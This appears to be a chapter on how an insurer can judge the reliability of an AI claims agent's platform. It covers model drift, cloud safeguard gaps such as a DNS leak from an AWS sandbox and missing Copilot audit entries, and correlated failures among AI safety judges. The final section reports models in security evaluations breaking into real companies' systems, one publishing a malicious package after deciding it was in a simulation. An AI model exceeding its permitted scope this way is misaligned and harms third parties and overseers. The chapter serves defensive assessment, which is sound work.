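### Three faults that Anthropic's tests missed

A provider can also unintentionally serve something different from what it tested. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that degraded answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025.

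The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, initially 0.8 percent, to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the share of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", so someone who reached a wrong server was likely to return to it with the next message.

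The other two faults began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally gave a high probability to text that made no sense in context, so an English question might get an answer containing Thai characters. The other came from new code for choosing the next word. In December 2024 Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem. Its engineers later removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper fault that sometimes discarded the most probable word. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

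Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial releases didn't detect the degradation. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer in a test could still be correct. Each fault also had different symptoms on different hardware, and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. User complaints eventually prompted the investigation. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

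The effects also depended on where a customer bought the model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google Cloud's platform. The fault that produced stray characters didn't affect either platform. A test on one service could therefore have missed a fault on another, even though both offered a model with the same name.

If the claims agent had used Sonnet 4 directly from Anthropic that August and made one request per claim, the 0.8 percent rate would have meant about 16 affected claims a day. A daily test on 100 old claims would have included fewer than one affected request on average. The account doesn't report how often misrouted requests led to wrong answers, so some or all of the 16 claims might still have been handled correctly. But with no new model version, the insurer would have had nothing to explain a change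 in results and no reason to retest.

### Changes that void earlier evidence

Drift is a change in an agent's behaviour after testing, caused by an update to any part of the system. To notice such an update, the insurer needs a record of what it tested, such as the description of the deployment in an Agent Reliability Profile. Hsu and colleagues would include the service that runs the model and when the configuration was in force. The list of tools includes whatever each connected MCP server offers, so a server's operator could change the deployment by adding a function.

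Retesting everything after each change would be expensive, and Hsu and colleagues distinguish changes that void earlier evidence from those that need only a partial retest or none. For the claims agent, the rules might look like this:

| Change | Evidence the insurer should stop relying on |
| --- | --- |
| New model version | All failure rates measured with the old one |
| New harness, or a new way of shortening long sessions | All failure rates measured in the old one |
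| New or removed filter, or a change to its settings | Rates for manipulated claims, and for honest claims that the filter wrongly blocks |
| New tool, or a new function on an existing server | Rates for any claim on which the agent could use it, and any finding that a harmful action was impossible |
| Broader credential | Tests showing that the agent could not reach certain records |
| Move to another cloud service or type of hardware | All rates, until a sample of each claim type gives similar results |
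| New kind of insurance, or a new country | The task mix, and rates for claims unlike those already tested |
| Rewritten instructions | Rates for every type of claim that the instructions affect |

Correcting a typing error on the claims form would probably void nothing.

Hsu and colleagues also mention letting evidence expire after a fixed number of days unless someone renews it, which would help with changes the provider never announces.

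### What version pinning fixes

The usual defence against drift is version pinning. Many providers offer a general model name that points to the latest version and a more specific name for one dated version. A customer that pins uses the specific name, so its agent stays on that version until the customer changes the setting. The version behind a general name can change, and OpenAI cautions in the Astra system card that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it evaluated at launch.

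Pinning would have prevented the surprise described earlier, when an agent on a new Claude model asked a second agent to write a fix. The insurer should pin wherever the platform allows it and keep numbered copies of its own instructions, tool definitions and settings. If a retest goes badly, its engineers can restore the old parts one at a time to find the cause.

Pinning a model version normally fixes only the model. The platform can still replace the harness or adjust a filter. It can also move the model to different servers, and Anthropic's 2025 faults affected customers who had not changed models. Pinning also doesn't prove that the endpoint serves that version.

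An old version can also become less safe even if its behaviour doesn't change, because attackers learn what works on it. The insurer also misses improvements by pinning, such as the rise from 96.23 to 99.79 percent in OpenAI's injection test. Eventually the provider retires the old version, and the insurer has to move to a new one on the provider's schedule. The insurer should therefore start testing the replacement while the pinned version is still available, by running both on the same past claims with the payment function disconnected and examining every claim where the results differ.

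## How platform safeguards have failed, and who noticed

Running two versions of an agent on the same past claims can reveal a change in its decisions but not a gap in the safeguards around it, because the agent would pay the same claims whether or not its sandbox was secure. Deployers have often learned of such gaps from outsiders who discovered them, through testing or by accident, and published what they found.

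The cases below concern failures in default permissions, sandbox isolation, data filters and activity logs. None of the researchers reported that anyone had exploited these failures against a real customer.

### The default identity in Google's Agent Engine

An agent on a cloud platform acts under an identity whose permissions determine which files it can open. If the deployer doesn't create an identity for the agent, the platform supplies one. Google calls this a service agent, an account that Google manages so that one of its services can reach resources in the customer's project. Deployers tend to assume that the default identity permits little beyond what the agent needs to run.

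*Double Agents* describes a test of that assumption by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The researchers built an agent to reveal its own credentials and deployed it on Vertex AI Agent Engine, Google's service for hosting agents. With those credentials, they could read everything in every storage bucket in the customer's project. They could also download private software images that Google's service runs on, which ordinary customer accounts could not open.

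If the insurer had hosted its claims agent in the project where it keeps payroll files, the agent's default identity could have read those files too. The agent's instructions would not have mentioned payroll, and a replay of old claims would have shown no errors.

Other boundaries held. The agent's access token had broad default scopes that included Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers couldn't edit them. But to access that data, the agent's identity also needed a matching permission, which Google doesn't grant by default. Google also told Unit 42 that its controls stop the service agent from altering the images other customers run.

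The failure was that the default permissions were broader than a deployer would reasonably expect, though Unit 42 cites no promise by Google that they would be narrow. Google responded by revising its documentation to explain which accounts and resources the service uses. It also advised customers to replace the default identity with their own service account, limited to what the agent needs, which leaves customers to narrow the permissions themselves. Google has since changed how it deploys these agents, and Unit 42 warns that its original code may no longer work.

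Unit 42 doesn't give dates for its report to Google or for Google's changes, so it isn't clear how long the defaults were this broad. The OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, dates the public disclosure to 31 March 2026. The word "exploited" in its title is misleading, since Unit 42 attacked only an agent it had built for the purpose.

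*Double agent service agent privilege escalation in Google Vertex AI*, from XM Cyber, another security company, reports a separate problem with the same kind of identity. An attacker with minimal permissions in a customer's project could take over a much more powerful service agent. XM Cyber says Google replied that the services were "working as intended".

A customer could have found the storage problem by comparing the service agent's permissions, which Google lists in its documentation, with what the agent's task required. The access to Google's private images would have been harder to foresee. Unit 42 found the names of those image stores in its own deployment's logs.

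### A sandbox that let name lookups out

AWS's agent platform, AgentCore, includes a sandbox called Code Interpreter. A claims agent might use it to add up a spreadsheet of repair costs. The customer chooses how much network access each session gets. AWS originally described one setting, Sandbox mode, as providing "complete isolation with no external access".

The sandbox could still make DNS lookups, which turn a name such as example.com into a numerical address. If the nearest DNS server doesn't have the address, it passes the query to the server responsible for that name, which can belong to anyone. A query and its answer can each carry a small amount of information, so code inside the sandbox could exchange data with an outsider through lookups alone.

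This happened because AWS's customers wanted Sandbox mode to work with files in S3, the company's storage service, and a program has to look up S3's address before using it.

In *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter's 'Sandbox' mode allows DNS queries* (2026), the security company BeyondTrust describes how it found the gap. Its researchers had the sandbox contact a server they were monitoring. The attempt appeared to fail inside the sandbox, but the server recorded a DNS lookup. A customer who ran the same test and read only the sandbox's output would have concluded that the isolation worked.

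BeyondTrust reported the gap on 1 September 2025, and AWS reproduced it three days later. AWS released a fix on 1 November but told BeyondTrust on 17 November that it had withdrawn the fix "due to other factors". On 23 December, AWS decided to change the description of Sandbox mode instead of the product. A week later, it rated the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10 and sent the researcher a $100 gift card.

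BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026. AWS closed the gap on 15 April, seven and a half months after the first report but only 30 days after publication.

Unit 42 had meanwhile found the same gap and reported it to AWS on 17 November, the day AWS told BeyondTrust about the withdrawn fix. So AWS had reports from two companies while apparently still promising complete isolation in its documentation.

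AWS said in a public statement, which BeyondTrust reproduces, that the service was working as expected. It said that Sandbox mode substantially restricts the network, that S3 requires lookups, and that customers who need complete isolation should use VPC mode, in which the sandbox joins a private network that the customer configures. AWS is partly right, because the product had always worked this way and only the description was wrong. But the issue's severity score of 7.5 is high for expected behaviour, and AWS eventually changed the product.

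Rewording the documentation also moves risk to the customer. If a contract warrants that a service will perform materially as documented, the insurer would have had a claim under the old wording but not under the new. An insurer that chose Sandbox mode in October would have had to reread the documentation in the new year to learn that it was now responsible for the risk from name lookups.

Switching to VPC mode may not prevent DNS leaks either. Gebala claims in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* that this mode also lets DNS lookups out. He is one practitioner, and his article refers to an auditing tool he wrote, but his claim fits the advice Unit 42 passes on, that customers in VPC mode who want to prevent DNS leaks can add a separate DNS firewall.

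The gap was dangerous only in combination with other failures. An attacker had to get code running in the sandbox, perhaps through prompt injection or by compromising one of the more than 270 outside software packages it includes. The agent's credential also had to give access to something worth stealing. BeyondTrust found that a default role in AgentCore's starter toolkit could read every S3 bucket in the customer's account and had full access to the secrets stored there. If the agent had that role in this sandbox, an attacker could have used it to read the payroll and send it out.

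Unit 42 adds that customers who trust a sandbox often give it powerful credentials that they would never give to a machine on the open internet. Trust in the sandbox's isolation therefore made the gap more harmful.

Unit 42 also reported that the internal service that gives hosted agents their credentials didn't require a session token, a standard protection against certain attacks. From 14 February 2026, AWS required the token for newly deployed agents. It let customers turn off access without a token for older agents, but this helped only those who knew they had to do it.

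### A confidentiality label that Copilot ignored

A data filter works earlier than a content filter and determines what the model may read. In Microsoft 365, an employee can label an email "Confidential", and the employer can set a data loss prevention policy to stop automated tools from accessing labelled material. The employer then assumes Copilot won't use that email in an answer.

In early 2026, Copilot's chat feature was summarising labelled emails in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders. According to Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised*, the fault was first detected on 21 January, and Microsoft began releasing a fix in early February. Nobody has established when the fault began. CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails* says it may have affected confidential emails from any time before 20 February.

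Microsoft told customers about the fault through a service alert for administrators. TahawulTech reports that the notice also appeared on a support dashboard for England's National Health Service, with the fault attributed to a "code issue". The health service told the BBC that the fault had not exposed patient information.

Microsoft told Fox News that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. It said its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", but that Copilot had not behaved as intended. It said it had since deployed a configuration update worldwide.

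The first point is fair, since people can already open their own drafts. But a label like this is meant to keep the text out of AI-generated answers, which people copy and forward, not to keep authors away from their own emails. The policies stayed intact only in the sense that the settings hadn't changed.

The difference would matter more for an agent that can send email. Suppose one of the insurer's claim handlers drafts a confidential note about suspected fraud. An agent with access to the handler's mailbox could include the suspicion in a reply to the claimant, even if everyone's access rights were set correctly.

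A customer could have caught the Copilot fault by putting a labelled email containing an invented word in every mail folder and asking Copilot about that word. A test that used only the inbox might well have passed, because the reported fault affected two other folders.

### Logs with missing entries

A firm that uses Microsoft 365 relies on its audit log to find out who opened which files. Microsoft documents that once an organisation enables auditing, the system logs Copilot activity without further configuration, so customers naturally assume that the log is complete.

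Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* describes a failure in Copilot's audit logging. In July 2025 Zack Korman, who works for Pistachio, a security-training company, was trying to generate log entries to test a product when he noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the log recording which file it had used. This could happen when Copilot's answer didn't link to the file. Users could ask for an answer without a link, but the omission also happened by chance, which is how Korman found it.

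He reported the fault to Microsoft on the day he found it, and Microsoft released the full fix on 17 August. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Michael Bargury, founder of an AI start-up, had publicly described the fault much earlier, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024.

Microsoft told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. Failing to tell customers is harder to defend for a logging fault than for most faults, such as a leaking sandbox, because repairing the log does not restore the entries it has already missed. An investigator who relies on last year's log may wrongly conclude that an employee never accessed a file. The insurer could replace the missing entries only from records it had kept itself.

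An audit report might not reveal the problem either. An auditor who retrieves sample logs from each month learns that the platform stores and protects them. To find a missing entry, someone has to perform a known action and then look for its record. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes asking Copilot, after the fix, to summarise a file without linking to it, then confirming that the log named the file. Any customer with a Copilot licence could have run the same check a year earlier.

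A similar fault affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. Microsoft publishes a list of the administrative events it logs there. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes how researchers created an agent, changed its settings and waited 24 hours for the entries to arrive. Four kinds of event on Microsoft's list never appeared:

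- a change to how users log in to the agent
- a change to its detailed activity logging
- sharing the agent with other users
- publishing a new version

Someone with editing rights could therefore have opened the agent to anonymous users and turned off conversation logging without creating an audit entry for either change.

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reported the gap on 2 September 2025. Microsoft fixed all four events by 5 October, and Datadog confirmed this on 15 October. By 13 November, the changes to login and to detailed logging, the two events an intruder would most want to hide, had stopped appearing in Datadog's tests. After several exchanges and another attempted fix, Microsoft said on 2 March 2026 that its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. Datadog still saw the problem when it published its findings eight days later.

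In both this case and the AWS sandbox case, a fix didn't last. A customer that tested the Copilot Studio log only once, in mid-October, would have found it complete.

### An open endpoint on Modal

Harm can also pass through a platform whose safeguards work. In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents in a security evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July. Modal, which rents out computing power for running other firms' code, said that its own platform was not compromised during the intrusion and that the agents used an endpoint one of its customers had left open.

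An open endpoint is an address at which a program accepts requests without checking who is sending them. The platform is usually responsible for isolating customers' programs from one another, while the customer decides who may call a program. If Modal's account is right, an auditor could have tested its isolation that week and correctly found nothing wrong.

Modal has an interest in this account, and it is in a much better position than outsiders to know whether its isolation failed. The claim about the endpoint is easier to check, because the customer can examine its own configuration. The design is also debatable, since a platform can require a login for every endpoint unless the customer turns that requirement off. This would limit access to endpoints by default, as a narrower default identity would limit what agents can access.

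The insurer also has an endpoint of its own, a payment function that accepts requests from outside. If the function didn't check who sent a request, a stranger could collect $500 at a time, bypassing the agent, the sandbox and the filter. An engineer can test this from a home computer by sending a request without a credential and checking that the function refuses it.

### Why flaws in cloud services often get no public number

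Security teams track flaws through Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public programme that numbers each listed flaw. If the insurer runs a database on its own machines, a scanner can compare the installed version with the published flaws and list what needs updating. Microsoft and other large vendors assign the numbers for their own products.

This works well for software that customers install. The provider of a hosted service repairs it centrally and customers have nothing to update, so cloud companies traditionally did not disclose flaws they had fixed. The programme's rules supported this for a time. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) quotes a 2019 rule under which a cloud flaw could receive a number only if it "requires customer or peer action to resolve".

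The rules have since become more demanding. Under the newer version, described in Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024), vendors should disclose a flaw and assign it a CVE number if it could cause significant harm or if it requires action or a risk assessment by someone other than the vendor. Microsoft promised to assign CVE numbers to critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't need to do anything. SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities* reports that Google Cloud has made a similar promise.

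Both promises cover only critical flaws, and Microsoft decides which flaws qualify. It rated the missing Copilot log entries "important", one level below critical, and assigned no number. Korman accepts that this followed Microsoft's policy but thinks the policy is based on a misreading of the rule, because the rule also covers flaws that require other parties to assess their risk. His reading seems better, since a hospital or insurer that has relied on incomplete logs for a year has a risk to assess and can't do so unless someone tells it about the flaw.

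A flaw can also go without a CVE number because the vendor decides it isn't a flaw. Once AWS had documented that Sandbox mode makes DNS lookups, those lookups counted as a feature, and neither BeyondTrust nor Unit 42 gives a CVE number for the gap. Google's reply to XM Cyber that the behavior was "working as intended" has the same effect.

Cloud companies sometimes publish flaws that customers can't fix. In August 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) disclosed that AgentCore's managed harness had let a logged-in user trigger a connected tool directly, bypassing the model and the controls around it. Two outside researchers had reported that a check to reject such requests was missing, and AWS added it itself at the end of July. AWS told customers that they didn't need a workaround.

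A deployer could still use this bulletin to check whether something had already gone wrong, because "No customer action required" usually means only that there is nothing to install. If the insurer had used that harness with its payment function, it could have searched its ledger for payments made before 31 July that no model had requested.

Two weeks earlier, AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) covered a flaw in the AgentCore toolkit that customers install on their own machines. A scanner could find the outdated toolkit but couldn't have found the harness flaw, because the harness runs on AWS's systems.

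Microsoft marks the flaws that need no customer action so that customers can filter out those notices. This is reasonable, because reading notices takes time and a security team that gets hundreds about faults it can't fix may miss one that it can. But an insurer that uses the filter won't see the best public record of how its provider's controls have failed, which it would need to decide how far to rely on those controls.

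The numbers are a poor basis for comparing platforms, because a provider that publishes every serious flaw will look worse than one that publishes few. The insurer could also search the CVE database for AgentCore and find the harness flaw but miss the sandbox problem.

### What outsiders cannot find

Here are the gaps in the four safeguards side by side.

| Gap | Who found it | How long it lasted | What customers were told | What the vendor changed | How a customer could have seen it |
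| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's default identity | Unit 42 | Unknown | Revised documentation | Documentation, and later the deployment process | Compare the identity's permissions with the agent's task |
| AWS's sandbox | BeyondTrust, then Unit 42 | At least seven and a half months | Revised documentation | Documentation, then the product | Watch for lookups from a server outside the sandbox |
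| Copilot and labelled email | Unclear | At least two weeks | Service alert | Product | Put labelled test emails in every folder |
| Copilot's file log | Bargury, then Korman | About a year or more | Nothing | Product | Perform a known action and look for its entry |
| Copilot Studio's log | Datadog | About four weeks or more, with two events unreliable again from November | No notice in Datadog's timeline | Product, with incomplete success | Compare Microsoft's list of events with the log |

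A customer could have seen every one of these gaps from its own account. This offers limited reassurance, because it largely reflects how the cases became public. Outside researchers also work from customer accounts, so they can publish only what those accounts reveal.

Faults deeper inside a platform reach the public only if the provider finds them and decides to disclose them. The Stack's *Microsoft pushes patches for a trio of critical Azure vulnerabilities* describes three flaws that Microsoft found through internal testing. Microsoft published them under its 2024 promise to disclose such flaws, although users didn't have to do anything. Before that promise, it might never have made them public. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* include a critical flaw from 2026 that could have let an attacker take over other customers' code repositories. A firm that watched only its own account would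 have had little chance of noticing the flaw before Google disclosed it.

The public record can make it seem that outsiders catch every flaw in a platform, because it omits flaws that the provider repairs quietly and flaws that nobody finds. Suppose a platform has 100 flaws, of which 20 are visible from a customer's account. Outsiders find and publish 15 of those, the provider finds and quietly repairs 50 of the hidden ones, and nobody finds the rest. The public record then contains only the 15 flaws that outsiders found, which are 15 percent of the total.

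The real proportions are unknown, but the published gaps seem to have been fairly easy to find. Two companies reported the sandbox gap within eleven weeks of each other, and two people independently noticed the holes in Copilot's file log, one of them by accident.

The researchers' commercial interests can also distort the record. Palo Alto Networks, BeyondTrust, Datadog and Pistachio all sell security products or training, and a dramatic finding is good publicity, so there is reason to read their descriptions of possible damage with some care. There is less reason to doubt that the gaps exist, since AWS and Microsoft reproduced the faults reported to them and Google revised its documentation.

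If the insurer ran every check in the table's last column on the made-up platform with 100 flaws and found nothing, it would have good evidence about some of the 20 visible flaws but almost none about the other 80.

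## How much a second check adds when both can miss the same failure

Since the insurer can see so few of its platform's flaws, it might add its own check, such as a second AI model that reviews each payment before it is sent. Suppose the check's vendor reports a miss rate (the share of real failures it fails to catch) of 10 percent. That figure is an average over all failures, including many that the platform's filter would have stopped. The insurer needs to know the miss rate on the failures the platform missed, which can be several times higher.

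### The joint miss rate

Suppose the platform's filter misses a share p of harmful actions and the insurer's check misses a share q. For each action, let X be 1 if the filter misses it and 0 if the filter catches it, and let Y be the same for the insurer's check. The product XY is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance:

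joint miss rate = pq + Cov(X, Y)

The correlation r is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), so:

joint miss rate = pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies this formula to layers of protection around a language model. The formula is exact as long as both checks evaluate the same actions and neither changes the other's input. Simply multiplying the two miss rates assumes that r is zero.

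Take 1,000 harmful actions, with p at 5 percent and q at 10 percent. The filter misses 50 of them, and the second check's value depends on r:

| Correlation r | Actions that slip past both | Share of the filter's misses that the second check catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 18 | 64% |
| 0.4 | 31 | 38% |
| 0.69 | 50 | 0% |

The last row shows the highest correlation possible with these miss rates, about 0.69. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) gives this maximum as √(p(1−q) / (q(1−p))), where p is the smaller miss rate and q is the larger. A correlation of 0.4 is more than halfway to this maximum, at which the second check adds nothing.

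A less accurate check can therefore be the better choice if its misses are independent of the filter's. Such a check with a 40 percent miss rate would let 20 harmful actions through, compared with 31 for the check with the 10 percent miss rate and a correlation of 0.4.

Even that check would stop 19 harmful actions that would otherwise have succeeded. Whether it is worth adding depends partly on how many honest claims it blocks, since either check can block a claim on its own. If each wrongly stops 2 percent of honest claims, the two together could stop up to 4 percent, or about 80 claims a day. Measuring safeguards separately can also understate how often they wrongly block requests when used together. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined the individual results for seven safeguards, they got a false-refusal rate of 60 percent, but the assembled system's measured rate was 83 percent.

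### Why independent teams make the same mistakes

Software engineers met this problem decades ago with N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method's benefits depend on the versions failing independently.

Knight and Leveson tested whether 27 versions of one program failed independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, 1986). Programmers at two universities wrote the versions independently from the same specification, according to Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, 1990). Each version was extremely reliable, but more than one failed on the same input far more often than expected. Ganssle, who edits an embedded software publication, reports that each version went through a million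 tests and that the experimenters rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of making inaccurate statements about it. Knight and Leveson's original conclusion covered only "the particular problem" that the programmers had solved. The experiment showed that using separate teams does not guarantee separate failures, but it did not show that extra versions are useless.

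Brilliant and colleagues studied the faults and concluded that minor differences in the teams' development environments would do little to reduce correlated failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs, no experiment can justify assuming that two versions fail independently. An insurer tolerates far more errors than an aircraft maker, so it has a better chance of measuring how often failures overlap.

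A model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985 explains why independent work can produce correlated failures. As *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) describes it, teams may fail on different test cases, but they find the same cases easy and the same cases difficult. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. Two teams that work separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

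joint failure rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Under this model, separately built versions fail together, on average, at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, because the variance in difficulty across inputs can't be negative. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose the insurer's AI reviewers each check the same 1,000 harmful payments. Every reviewer stops 900 of them because they are obviously harmful. The other 100 are for damage that happened just before a policy began, and each reviewer misses half of those at random. Each reviewer therefore misses 50 payments, or 5 percent of the total. If the reviewers' misses were independent across all 1,000 payments, two reviewers would both miss 2.5 payments on average. Instead, they would both miss 25 on average, ten times as many, although neither reviewer influences the other.

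Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to cover different development methods. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) sets out their version, in which each method has its own difficulty function:

joint failure rate = (average of θ_A × average of θ_B) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, this covariance can be negative, so two methods can miss fewer of the same failures than they would if they were independent. Suppose the harmful payments now include 100 with forged invoices as well as the 100 with date problems, and the AI reviewer spots every forgery. The second check is a clerk who has the signed policies and catches every date problem but misses half of the forgeries. Each check still misses 5 percent of the harmful payments, but they never miss the same one.

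Real methods rarely complement each other this well. Engineers call the deliberate choice of different methods "forcing diversity". It works best when the choices are logically unrelated and lead to failures for different reasons. If a second clerk had the same training and the same files, the original model would mostly apply again.

### Mistakes that language models share

Buying models from several companies may be a cheap way for firms to get diversity, but programs written with different models can still fail on the same tests. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with 48 programs, each from a different combination of harness, model and programming language. Most of the programs never failed in a million tests, but failures coincided on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software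 Diversity for Reliability Improvement* is more hopeful, concluding that language models do not remove correlated failures but do supply many varied programs whose differences engineers can exploit.

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Models with shared characteristics agreed more. When two of Meta's Llama models, one based on the other, were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97 percent of the time. For a model from Google and one from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87 percent, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so an insurer that chooses the two most accurate reviewers may get two that make the same mistakes.

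The quantity r measures how often two checks miss the same failure, but not how often they give the same wrong answer. That agreement determines whether anyone could notice the mistake by comparing the answers. If one reviewer values a repair at $200 and another at $900, the insurer knows that at least one is wrong. If both wrongly say $380, the second estimate makes the mistake look more credible.

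Adding reviewers and taking a vote may not help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but the vote did not always select the right answer.

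*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that AI judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. If the insurer's reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the claims agent, it may be most lenient in the cases where the agent needs correcting.

The most direct evidence about agents comes from Yang, who tested five safeguards on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. Four of the safeguards were AI judges, and the fifth was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text.

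| Pair of checks | Separate miss rates | Joint rate if independent | Measured joint rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The formula above gives a correlation of about 0.43 between the two judges' misses. Although the rules were less accurate than either judge, pairing them with a judge worked much better than pairing the two judges.

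A check's accuracy alone also poorly predicted how much it would add to other checks. Yang added rules for cloud systems, which cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent when referrals to a human counted as misses, but no trio of judges had missed any of the additional actions these rules caught. By the same count, a crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7 percent of harmful actions but caught two or three that each trio had missed.

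Fixed rules will probably help less in practice. Their developers had added some of the rules after seeing test cases that exposed gaps. On a set of actions from outside the project, the rules missed 52.9 percent, and their overlap with the judges was about halfway between independence and the maximum. Yang's tests also didn't include attacks adapted to the safeguards, and an attacker who knows a fixed rule can avoid it.

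Alotaibi and Ahmed did use attackers that adapted, and their results were less encouraging. They first attacked a model with no safeguards twice by the same method, and the two runs succeeded on many of the same harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.62. They then measured the correlation between failures for pairs of safeguards, and no pair clearly differed from 0.62. Much of the overlap may come from some requests being easy to get past any safeguard, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The best safeguard let through 3 percent of attacks by one method and 19 percent by another, so miss rates and correlations depend on the attack method as well as the safeguard.

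Two judges may make the same mistakes because some cases are hard or because the judges share a weakness. The distinction matters to a buyer because using a judge from a different vendor could fix a shared weakness, while hard cases need a different method. Yang's data could not settle which cause was larger, since difficulty accounted for 32 to 62 percent of the overlap, depending on how Yang measured it.

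### One open connection in four companies' tests

Checks can also fail together because they rely on the same false assumption about the system around them. In August and September 2026, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. Both tests involved Irregular, which ComplexDiscovery describes as a security-testing company.

*Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a "misconfiguration by Irregular" that gave its model internet access. The model then exploited a flaw in another company's service. *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* (The Business Times) reports that breaches by Google's model, Gemini, affected three companies in May. One had the same name as the fictional company Gemini was supposed to target. In the other two cases, Gemini found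 credentials in public code repositories. Google said the model stopped in all three cases.

Anthropic had disclosed three similar breaches on 30 July. According to its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Irregular supplied the test environment, and Anthropic's prompt told the model it had no internet access. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies. OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) describes the same kind of breach in an environment run by Irregular.

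In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular traces all these disclosures to one underlying issue in a single test scenario. Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different scenarios. Both companies say models could reach the internet when they were not supposed to.

Everyone had assumed that the tests were sealed off, and the models had been told so. Anthropic ran the models without their usual filters and monitoring, which it considers safe only if the test environment is properly contained. Early in its run, Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. The model's own restraint might have been a last safeguard, but it depended on the same assumption as the containment. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one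 cause defeats two or more checks at once.

The four developers had their own models and security staff, yet the problem went unnoticed for months. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July. It reviewed 141,006 test runs, found its three incidents and notified Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI two days later and also alerted Meta. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the same outside partner had built that test.

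Irregular points out that the breaches were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs were already full of attacks the models were supposed to attempt. A second reviewer who held the same belief about the internet could easily have mistaken a real target in those logs for a simulated one.

A different kind of monitoring worked in a separate incident at AISI. OpenAI says AISI began a test on 25 July with internet access deliberately switched on, and models took actions outside the test's scope. On 28 July, security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and AISI contained the activity within about an hour. AISI had more reason to watch the connection because it knew the connection was open. But a network traffic monitor could also have revealed the open connection at Irregular, regardless of what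 the prompt told the model.

American security agencies now recommend checks of this kind for tests of highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes their guidance from 16 October 2026. The agencies advise operators to restrict network access to an approved list of addresses and send the traffic through a monitored gateway. They also advise placing canaries, decoys that raise an alarm if an agent reaches something outside its limits, and confirming that containment works before restarting an agent after an incident.

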